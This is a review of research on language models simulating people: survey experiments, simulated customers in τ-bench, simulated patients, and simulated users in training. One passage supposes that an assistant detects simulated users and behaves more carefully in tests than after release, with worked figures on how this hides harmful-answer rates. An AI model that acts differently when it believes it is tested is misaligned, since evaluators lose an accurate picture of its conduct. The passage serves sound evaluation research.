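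In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave out disappointing results. GPT-4 answered as participants with varied demographic profiles, and the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results do not explain the accuracy.

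The sizes of the effects were much less accurate. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the later version of the study in Nature, writes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If three messages raised customers' willingness to use the assistant by 1, 2 and 4 points, and the model predicted 2, 4 and 8, the correlation would be perfect and the shop would correctly choose the third message. But if a message had to gain at least 3 points to be worth its cost, the shop would also wrongly approve the second. If it used the predicted effects to plan an experiment with real customers, it would recruit only a quarter of the people it needed.

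Bickley also notes that predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants, and that averaging the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone. The version in Nature adds 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments. The correlations were lower for these megastudies, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Even a high correlation on unpublished results can come mostly from easy comparisons. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), GPT-4 forecast the results of an unpublished experiment on how people judge someone who expresses anger. Its average forecasts correlated with the observed effects at 0.89, about as well as forecasts by researchers in the field. But participants rated six characteristics, and most of the correlation came from differences between these characteristics. The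 effects of the angry person's gender and the participant's gender were unexpectedly small. A forecaster who knew which ratings anger affects most could therefore have done well without knowing anything about the effects of gender.

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, not only what they answer in a survey. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) examined whether models can also predict the results of these experiments. *The AI interviewer*, which reviews such work, reports an accuracy of about 78% over 276 economics experiments. Published findings may well be in a model's training data, so some of this accuracy could come from memorized results.

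### Effects that do not replicate

The same review describes a project by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted the sizes of the effects. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a message about privacy might persuade older customers but put off younger ones. A shop relying on a model that predicts only the main effect would send both groups the same message.

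A model can be right even when its results don't match a published experiment. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large project that repeated human studies in fields including economics, education and sociology. A perfect simulator of people should also fail to reproduce the findings that failed with new human participants.

*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* describes a test of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on a psychology study about motivation. The original study found that people were more willing to pursue their goals after reading about a natural event described as structured rather than random, by 0.49 standard deviations. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies with new participants, found a difference of −0.02. GPT-3.5 gave 0.06, which agrees with the larger and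 more recent human study.

Some failures in the same comparison can't be blamed on the original research. In six studies, GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time, as if the question had one correct answer, which left too little variation to analyse. In another study, two answers that were positively correlated among people were negatively correlated in the simulation.

Such reversals can escape the usual checks. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, examined programs that predict people's behaviour from a written description of an experimental task. Researchers typically train such a program on some cases and test it on others from the same experiments. Both sets then contain the same accidental patterns in wording, so a program that relies on those patterns scores well. When Schlegelmilch and Dome applied these programs to new experimental conditions, some predictions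 were highly inaccurate and even reversed the true relationship.

### When the treatment changes the person

A simulated experiment can also go wrong because its two groups contain different kinds of people. *The Illusion of Intervention*, by a team at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a persona described only as a 30-year-old man, who talks to one of two AI health coaches. The first coach discusses his exercise in technical terms, and the second talks about physical activity more generally.

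The persona's description includes few details about him, so the language model fills in the rest from the conversation. In the texts it learned from, people who have technical conversations about exercise are more likely to be athletes, so the model may answer the technical coach as a serious athlete and the other coach as a less active man. If the less active man reports more satisfaction, his coach may have been more helpful, or the model may have played someone easier to please.

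The team calls this change user drift. In an experiment with people, a coin toss decides who gets which coach, and neither the toss nor the coach can change how athletic a participant was beforehand. A language model has no such fixed past to draw on, so it infers who the person is from everything in the prompt, including the treatment.

The bias has a simple formula. Let μ(a, b) be the average response to version a of a treatment among the kind of people the model plays when it sees version b. With versions 0 and 1, the simulated experiment measures

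μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0),

which changes the treatment and the people at the same time. The true effect holds the people fixed, and the team averages it over both kinds of population:

½ × [μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 1) + μ(1, 0) − μ(0, 0)].

Subtracting the true effect from the measured one leaves the selection bias,

½ × [μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0) + μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)],

in which the treatment stays fixed and only the people change.

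Suppose the shop compares brief and detailed explanations of its refund rules, and customers rate their satisfaction from 0 to 100. The personas do not specify whether a shopper is confident or hesitant. Detailed explanations lower satisfaction by 5 points for both kinds of customer, but they also lead the model to simulate confident shoppers more often.

| Explanation | Confident shoppers | Hesitant shoppers | Share played as confident | Average |
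|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 80 | 50 | 50% | 65 |
| Detailed | 75 | 45 | 80% | 69 |

The simulation shows an improvement of 4 points, although the true effect is −5 points, so the shop would choose the worse version. The formula gives a selection bias of ½ × [(69 − 60) + (74 − 65)] = 9 points, which accounts for the difference.

Drift can also hide a real benefit. The same drift might be one reason GPT-4 overestimated treatment effects in the experiments that Hewitt and colleagues collected, if a persuasive message led the model to simulate people who already agreed with the message. This is a guess, since a model could also exaggerate people's reactions without changing which people it simulates.

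### Checking for drift

Researchers cannot see every trait the model has filled in, but they can ask about some that the treatment should not affect. Medical researchers call such a variable a negative control. For example, if a comparison of two vaccines seemed to show an effect on broken legs, the two groups probably differed from the start. In a simulated experiment, researchers can ask personas about their race or citizenship after the treatment. They ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that the answers do not influence one another.

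The team measured the difference between the two sets of answers with the total variation distance,

½ × Σ |P₁(z) − P₀(z)|, summed over all possible answers z,

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares giving each answer under the two versions. If 80% of the shop's personas call themselves confident shoppers after a detailed explanation and 50% do so after a brief one, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is rarely exactly zero, even without drift. With 30 conversations per version and a question that splits people evenly, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.1 on average.

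A poorly chosen control can miss real drift or raise a false alarm. Race may stay the same while patience or interest in technology changes, so a test that checks only race would miss the drift that matters. A false alarm occurs when the treatment can influence the control trait in real people. For example, a detailed explanation might make real customers feel more confident, so a developer would do better to ask how often they had shopped online in the past year than how confident they feel.

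The team tested six language models, usually with 100 personas described only by age and sex and 30 trials for each. In one experiment, the personas read a statement that favoured either stricter border security or making enforcement a lower priority, and then said how important it was to reduce illegal immigration. In two others, they discussed a book or a film with an AI assistant told to be positive or negative about it, and then said how likely they were to read or watch it.

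The simulated populations differed substantially between the two versions for most models. In the film experiment, the two oldest and smallest models showed very little drift, perhaps because they infer less about a person from context. If so, better models could drift more. But one of those two, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, drifted the most in the immigration experiment, so size alone does not determine how much a model drifts.

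### Fixing more attributes

A developer can reduce drift by describing each persona in more detail before the experiment starts. In the refund rules example, the shop could state whether each persona is a confident or a hesitant shopper and use the same description for both explanations. The simulation would then correctly show a loss of 5 points, if the model kept to the description.

The team did this in rounds. After each treatment, it asked the personas about further attributes, such as income or religion. For each persona, it picked one set of these answers at random from the two versions, added it to the description and restarted both conversations. It planned to continue until the answers on the negative controls were similar under both versions. Drawing equally from the two versions prevents either one from determining what kind of people take part.

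In the immigration experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models, although developers routinely include these details in personas. Adding religious belief and attendance generally reduced it, and adding answers to questions closely related to immigration, such as whether someone's community had recently seen many new immigrants, reduced it further. A shop testing a refund message would therefore probably gain more from specifying customers' past experience with refunds than their marital status.

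Drift fell consistently in the immigration experiment as the descriptions got longer. In the book and film experiments, it fell clearly for many models, including the larger Gemma 4, but hardly changed for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The estimated treatment effects also changed during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. A longer description helps only if the model still follows it when it answers. Gemma 4 was the best at repeating its assigned attributes after a conversation, and GPT-OSS was among the worst.

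Adding attributes also makes each conversation more expensive, because the descriptions get longer, and the simulated population can change as details accumulate. The team therefore recommends fixing only as many attributes as are needed to control the drift. It did not compare the adjusted effects with experiments on people. Its method can make two simulated groups more alike, but an experiment made up entirely of simulated people cannot establish transportability, that is, whether real customers would respond as those groups do.

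## Simulated users in tests of AI assistants

Unlike a simulated survey respondent, which only has to pick an answer, a simulated customer takes part in a conversation, where each message influences what the assistant does next. It may also grade the assistant at the end. τ-bench, the benchmark with the indebted shopper Mei Davis, is well suited to measuring the errors that simulated customers can cause, because researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep the assistant, the shop and the scoring the same.

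### One conversation, step by step

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reprints the hidden instruction for another retail task. The customer is Yusuf Rossi, who has received a mechanical keyboard and a smart thermostat. He wants to exchange them for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is full-size and backlit, he would rather exchange only the thermostat. He is detail-oriented and wants to settle everything in one go.

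The assistant cannot see any of this. It has the shop's rules and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. It asks the customer to identify himself, looks up his order, finds out what he wants, searches the stock for matching products and, once he agrees, records the exchange. Since the rules allow only one exchange per order, the task fails if Rossi mentions the backlight only after the assistant has exchanged his keyboard for one without it.

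When the customer ends the conversation, a program checks the database and the messages and scores the assistant 1 if everything is correct and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o, playing both customer and assistant, completed a version of this task in four of five attempts.

### The same assistant with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues had 451 participants play the customer, talk with an assistant based on GPT-5.2, and then rate it. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The team then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same assistant.

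The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest rate with any of them was 77.8%. The 63.6% figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap.

The models were easier customers. The contrast is clear for GPT-4o:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
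|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The participant could not say which order the purifier belonged to and needed eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the question in full sentences, thanked the assistant and finished in three messages. In an airline task, the assistant opened the wrong booking. The human customer twice replied "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help. People also wrote complaints such as "This is ridiculous", while the models used less accusatory language.

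A language model screened the human conversations and removed those in which the participant had not played the role properly. One of the researchers checked 51 of its decisions by hand. Of the 36 conversations it accepted, 34 were good, but it rejected 6 good ones. If it tended to reject people who wrote unusually little or behaved oddly, the real difference between human and simulated users could be somewhat larger.

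### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + E] / 6.

The four D terms cover how the customer writes, how much information each message gives, how the customer asks for and provides clarification, and how the customer reacts when something goes wrong. Each is an average over several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

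100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its share of very short messages scores about 7. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average absolute gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated and human customers across five levels of task difficulty, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. E is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's and people's ratings of the assistant, with the difference expressed as a percentage of the rating scale.

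The groups of people scored 92.7 when the team compared them with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, slightly less than the much older GPT-3.5, and four models fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The ranking stayed largely the same when the team retested five of the simulators with a different assistant.

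The index weights its six parts equally, which may not suit every purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 overall, but its calibration error of 0.081 was as low as the human groups'. GPT-5.1 behaved much more like people but had a higher error of 0.172. A shop that wants only a success rate might prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it would be relying on unrealistic behaviour that happened to produce a realistic total. The formula for the D terms also heavily penalises simulators for omitting rare behaviour. A simulator that never does something gets zero for that measure, whether people do it in 1% of their messages or in half of them.

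### Grades from customers and from the database

Some benchmarks also use the simulated customer's opinion of the assistant as a score. Zhou and colleagues examined the ratings from GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. It rated the assistant's resemblance to a human employee 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale. Its overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task.

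The participants' judgments also differed from the results of the database check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmark, since later audits found errors in some of its tasks and scoring, and it accepts only one result per task, even if another would be acceptable. But customers can also be wrong, because they see only the chat and may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's rules. The shop would need to measure separately how often its assistant follows the rules and how often customers are satisfied.

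### Telling the simulator to be difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more realistically with a prompt that told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The test covered one prompt and one model, so another prompt might work better.

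Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, describe a similar problem. When a developer writes instructions such as "be impatient", models tend to exaggerate them, and some models do so far more than others. The team instead extracted 7,275 behaviour profiles from more than 14,000 real conversations between people and language models, and had simulators follow those. On 600 test conversations, this raised how often simulated behaviour matched the real user's from 24.2% to 45.3%, averaged over five aspects of behaviour, so most of the behaviour still did not match. With these profiles, assistants succeeded in about 3% fewer τ-bench tasks, a change in the direction that Zhou and colleagues' results would suggest.

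### Whose behaviour the simulation matches

Zhou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. The American participants described themselves as white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and they came from three age groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o.

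The team first had four language models play the customer on all 115 retail tasks. The assistant's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If the shop compared its assistant with a rival's published score, a difference of this size could come entirely from the choice of simulated customer. Sonnet 4.5 is more capable, but it is also newer than τ-bench, and its training data may have included the tasks.

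The 18 tasks covered six levels of difficulty. The team had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, and chose three tasks that the assistant had completed in none of the runs, three that it had completed in one, and so on up to all five. With American participants, the assistant succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at those it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. The average gap between success rates with simulated customers and with participants was 15.1 percentage points over all levels.

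Some of that gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). Assistants will therefore tend to do better in any new test on tasks the team selected because they had always failed, and worse on tasks that had always succeeded. This weakens the claim that simulation underestimates assistants on the hardest tasks. The shortfall on the 60% tasks is harder to explain this way, though it is based on only three tasks.

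The differences between groups of people don't have this problem, since every group faced the same tasks and the same simulated results:

| Participants | Assistant's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
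| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Because of how the team chose the tasks, the simulated success rate averaged 50%. This almost exactly matched the real rate for speakers of Standard American English but was more than 10 points too high for speakers of AAVE. The difference between the two dialect groups remained after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The study cannot separate dialect from race, because it kept only white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

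Conversations with simulated customers and with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the customer for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones, for example because the customer misunderstood something or carried out only part of the instruction. A developer working from the simulated failures would spend most of the effort on the assistant's mistakes with orders, although it might do more good to help people notice and correct misunderstandings.

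Prompts had uneven effects here as well. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite brought the results closer to those of AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans, but farther from those of Standard American English speakers and Nigerians. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the average gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased the gap for Kenyans by 8.6 points. Adding a name and location therefore does not reliably bring a simulated customer closer to real customers from that place.

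### Patients who leave out symptoms

In medicine, an easy simulated user can make a dangerous product look safe. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave them scenarios written by doctors. In one of the ten scenarios, a student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

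The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. In another test, a language model played the patient and consulted the same three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

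People who used a model were less likely to name a relevant condition than people in the control group. Tests with simulated patients predicted the real success rate better than the models' own scores did, but still gave a rate nearly twice as high.

Much of the loss happened in two places. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, partly because people had not told them enough. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the important information. Second, participants often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and people's final lists were hardly more accurate.

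The simulation also failed to show which scenarios were difficult for people. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the simulated patients' score on each scenario to the human score. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. The slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the course of action. Each line was fitted to only ten points, so the margins of error are wide and a modest relationship is possible. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

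The three models date from 2024. Current ones have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would reduce the loss in conversation. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results with users. Their findings give reason for doubt, since the models they tested already had the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

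### Missing and invented behaviour

A simulated user can be unrealistic by never doing things that people do or by doing things that they don't. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in 24 simulators. They took 5,000 conversations about programming and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and language models. A model summarised each user's goal, and a simulator pursued that goal in a new conversation.

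Another model then described how each user, real or simulated, had behaved, for example how they made requests and whether they gave background information. A program turned the descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. Let P(c) be the share of real users in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(c) × ln[P(c) / Q(c)], summed over all clusters c,

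is large when real users often do something that the simulator rarely does. Swapping P and Q gives a measure that is large when the simulator often does something that real users rarely do. Suppose there were only two clusters, terse and talkative, and 30% of real users but 3% of simulated ones were terse. The first measure would be 0.46 and the second 0.25.

All 24 simulators behaved very differently from real users, and the gap was larger for writing than for programming. On a third measure, which combines the two directions and is zero for identical populations, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.246 for programming and 0.466 for writing, compared with 0.028 and 0.020 for two sets of real users with similar goals. On programming tasks, Gemini reproduced some demanding behaviour well, such as rejecting a proposed solution or pointing out an error. It failed to reproduce terse, businesslike and commanding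 messages, and added unrealistic enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells.

Some of the gap may be due to the difference in assistants. The real users talked to earlier assistants, while the simulators talked to a 2026 model, and real people might also write differently to a newer one. The comparison between two sets of real users does not control for this, because both sets come from WildChat.

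Combining two simulators can help if they behave differently. When Mehri and colleagues randomly chose Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the combined score for programming fell to 0.226. But many simulators are similar, and mixing similar ones brought no improvement. If several simulators give similar results for an assistant, this may therefore be because they make the same mistakes.

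Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two best general-purpose simulators in this study but among the worst in Zhou and colleagues' test on τ-bench. The two studies used different methods and different tasks. People behave differently when asking for help with a program than when returning a purifier, so a developer cannot assume that a simulator realistic in one setting will be realistic in another.

### Whether the ranking of assistants survives

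If simulated customers raised every assistant's score by 14 points, the shop could still use them to choose the best one. But the ranking may change if some assistants cope better than others with difficult people. Suppose one assistant succeeds with 90% of fluent customers and 40% of halting ones, while another succeeds with 84% of fluent customers and 60% of halting ones. In a simulation where 90% of customers are fluent and the rest are halting, the first assistant scores 85% and the second 81.6%. If only 60% of real customers are fluent, the first scores 70% and the second 74.4%.

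Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues could test this, because their human participants all used a single assistant. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, compared nine. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers either got help with a maths problem or wrote a document with an assistant, and rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user on the same tasks, and also did the rating. To compare the two orders, the team used Spearman's rank correlation,

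1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of assistants and d is the difference between an assistant's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical and averages zero if one of them is random.

For maths tutoring, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the simulator's prompt. With nine assistants, 0.97 means that two pairs of neighbours in the ranking have swapped places. For writing documents, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.47. At 0.17, the squared differences in rank add up to 100, compared with an average of 120 for a random order.

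The people who wrote documents had rated most assistants about equally, and only two, both small Phi-3 models, clearly lower. The simulation did the same with the weak assistants, so an ordinary correlation, which uses the ratings themselves and not just their order, was between 0.86 and 0.96 for the same data. The simulation could separate bad assistants from good ones but could not rank the good ones. People might not rank them reliably either. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases. Simulated and human rankings agreed better when they were based on the quality of the finished document instead of the conversation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

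Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants. For conversations about documents, 17 of the 18 had average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. Differences that small are little evidence of which assistant people would prefer.

Detailed user profiles raised the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 when maths problems were separated by difficulty, and from 0.55 to 0.70 when documents were separated by type. They did not improve the overall ranking of the nine assistants in maths, which was already good. However, GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the real person's conversation about the same task, so the simulator started with information that would not be available before an assistant's launch.

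Realistic messages did not guarantee realistic ratings. Researchers often check a simulator by having readers judge how human its messages look, as *VISTA* (2026), a simulation toolkit, did with two graduate students. In the maths conversations of Dou and colleagues, a simulator with instructions on writing style and length produced the messages that a language model found hardest to tell from a person's. Its rank correlation in the finer comparison was 0.63. A simulator with instructions on how to interact, such as when to ask for clarification, was easier to tell from a person but had a higher correlation, 0.77.

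Developers accept these uncertainties because simulation is much cheaper. In this study, a simulated conversation cost between 2 and 17 cents, while one with a person cost more than five dollars. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the assistants rank in the same order.

### The human participants were acting too

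The people in these studies were also following instructions, and did not really have an air purifier to return or a headache. One could object that the studies compare simulated users with people playing a role, and so show little about real customers.

The objection is partly valid for the success rates. Participants who misread an instruction may ask for the wrong product, and the database check then counts the conversation as a failure. Real customers can't misread their own wishes, although they can forget them or change their minds. Since Seshadri and colleagues traced most failures with people to the participants, some of those failures might not occur in a real shop. Real customers may also try harder because they want their money back, but they may be angrier and less patient than participants paid by the task. The assistant's true success rate could therefore be higher or lower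 than the one measured with role-players.

The objection is weaker for behaviour. The WildChat users had real programs to fix and real texts to write, and Mehri and colleagues found that they were terser and less grateful than simulated users, much as Zhou and colleagues had found with actors. This supports the claim that simulated users are unrealistically pleasant. However, the conversations do not show how often an assistant would have succeeded with each group, so they do not show how much this inflates a score.

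### When the assistant recognises the simulation

Even simulated users with perfectly realistic requests could make a safety test understate how often a model will, for example, help a user commit fraud. If the model detects that no real person is present, it may behave more carefully than it would after release. Suppose it gives a harmful answer in 4% of the conversations it treats as real and 0.5% of those it treats as tests, and it detects 90% of the simulated users. The test will show a rate of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%, but the rate with real users is almost five times as high.

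Simulated users can often be told apart from real ones. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this from descriptions of users' behaviour, and it was right 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator. Dou and colleagues showed GPT-4o a real and a simulated conversation and asked which user was real. On document tasks, its accuracy was 38 percentage points away from the 50% expected from guessing when the simulator had no profile or length limit, and about 7 points away with the most convincing prompt. Some clues are trivial. GPT-5-mini used long dashes in 59% of its messages as a customer, compared with 1.7% for people, and the prompt meant to make it more human raised this to 73%. Test data can also reveal that a user is simulated, as when a customer's email address ends in "example.com".

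These measurements show that the information is available to a model, but not that an assistant detects it during a conversation or changes its behaviour as a result. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same request in a real and a simulated conversation and comparing its replies.

Developers can also avoid simulating users by testing on logs of real conversations, where every user message is genuine. They remove the assistant's last reply, have the new model write its own, and check it for harmful or dishonest content. They need permission to use the logs and must remove personal details. The test covers only the kinds of people and requests in the logs, so our shop could not use it to prepare for its Japanese customers. It also works for only one reply at a time, because the next message in the log responds to what the old assistant wrote and may not fit the new reply.

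## Training AI assistants on simulated users

Old chat logs don't contain replies to a new assistant's messages, so developers who want to train the assistant on whole conversations usually have it talk to a simulated user many thousands of times.

The risk of relying on simulated users was known long before language models. In the 2000s, Jost Schatzmann and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train dialogue systems against different statistical models of users. A strategy learned with a crude user model could score well with that model but fail with a more sophisticated one. Developers who trained and tested with the same user model would miss this failure. Simulated users have since become much more varied. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders them from cooperative customers with a clear task to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones. Given Schatzmann's result,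 it is still an open question whether an assistant that has learned to handle any of them can also handle people.

### The training loop

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version of the loop. A program gives the simulated user a goal, such as rewriting a text more concisely, and hides it from the assistant. The simulated user and the assistant take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation or has written five messages. Two other language models then read the goal and the conversation and grade the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average grade is the reward.

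Some goals are easier than others, so a single grade says little about how well the assistant did. The program therefore runs five conversations from the same starting point and compares them. Conversation i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the average of the five rewards and s their standard deviation. If the rewards are 4, 6, 6, 7 and 7, the first conversation has an advantage of about −1.8 and the last two about 0.9 each. An update then makes the assistant's messages in the last two conversations more likely and those in the first less likely. This method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives every message in a conversation the same credit, even if a single bad one caused the low grade.

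One training run used nearly 100,000 conversations, in about 300 updates of 320 each, and took three days on eight processors. Dou and colleagues spent about five dollars on each conversation with a person, so at that rate the same run with people would have cost about half a million dollars.

### The user as the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever determines what happens after the learner acts. For a walking robot it is mostly physics, and for an assistant in a conversation it is mostly the user. If h is the conversation so far and a the assistant's latest message, the next situation depends on

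P(u | h, a),

the probability that the user replies with u. A simulated user replaces this distribution with another one, which is often much narrower. When the shop's assistant refuses a refund, real customers may argue, repeat themselves, leave or accept an exchange. If the simulated customer nearly always accepts the exchange, the assistant gets almost no practice with the others, however long training lasts.

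The loss grows with every reply, as in the simulation lemma. Suppose the simulator can produce only the kinds of reply that 60% of real users would give at any point. Then, in about 13% (0.6⁴) of real conversations with four independent user replies, the assistant would have seen every kind of reply in training.

Suh and colleagues describe experiments with Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in which programs trained with one another can settle on conventions that fail with human partners, while a program trained with an imitation of human players could coordinate with people. Developers could apply the same remedy to AI assistants by training simulated users on records of what real users write.

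### Learning to write the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built a user simulator, UserLM, by training a language model on about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chat logs. They trained it to write the user's messages rather than the assistant's, which a model normally learns to write when it is trained as an assistant.

GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted. The summaries were deliberately vague, because a model given every detail would simply repeat them. UserLM was trained to predict the user's first message from the summary, then the second message from the summary and the first exchange, and so on. After the assistant's last message, it was trained to predict a marker that ends the conversation, so a conversation with three user messages gave four training examples.

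To measure how well a model predicts real users' messages, the team used perplexity,

exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)], summed over the N words or word parts xᵢ,

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to what the user actually wrote next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. On conversations from a different collection, the version of UserLM with 8 billion parameters, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 7.4. An ordinary assistant model of the same size had 36.3.

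Assistant models also tend to slip out of role when they simulate users. In one test, a simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked for the answer, which a person who needed help would not know. As the simulated user, GPT-4o refrained from answering 39% of the time and UserLM-8b 94% of the time.

As an assistant on maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but they did not have people carry out the same tasks. UserLM-8b also added requirements that were missing from the original goal, such as forbidding certain built-in functions, more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users add requirements too, but if UserLM-8b adds more than they would, the lower score understates how well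 GPT-4o would do with real users.

### An experiment that changed only the user

Suh and colleagues tested whether the choice of simulated user affects the finished assistant. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant with the same judges and learning method, varying only the simulated user. All four versions of the simulated user started from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

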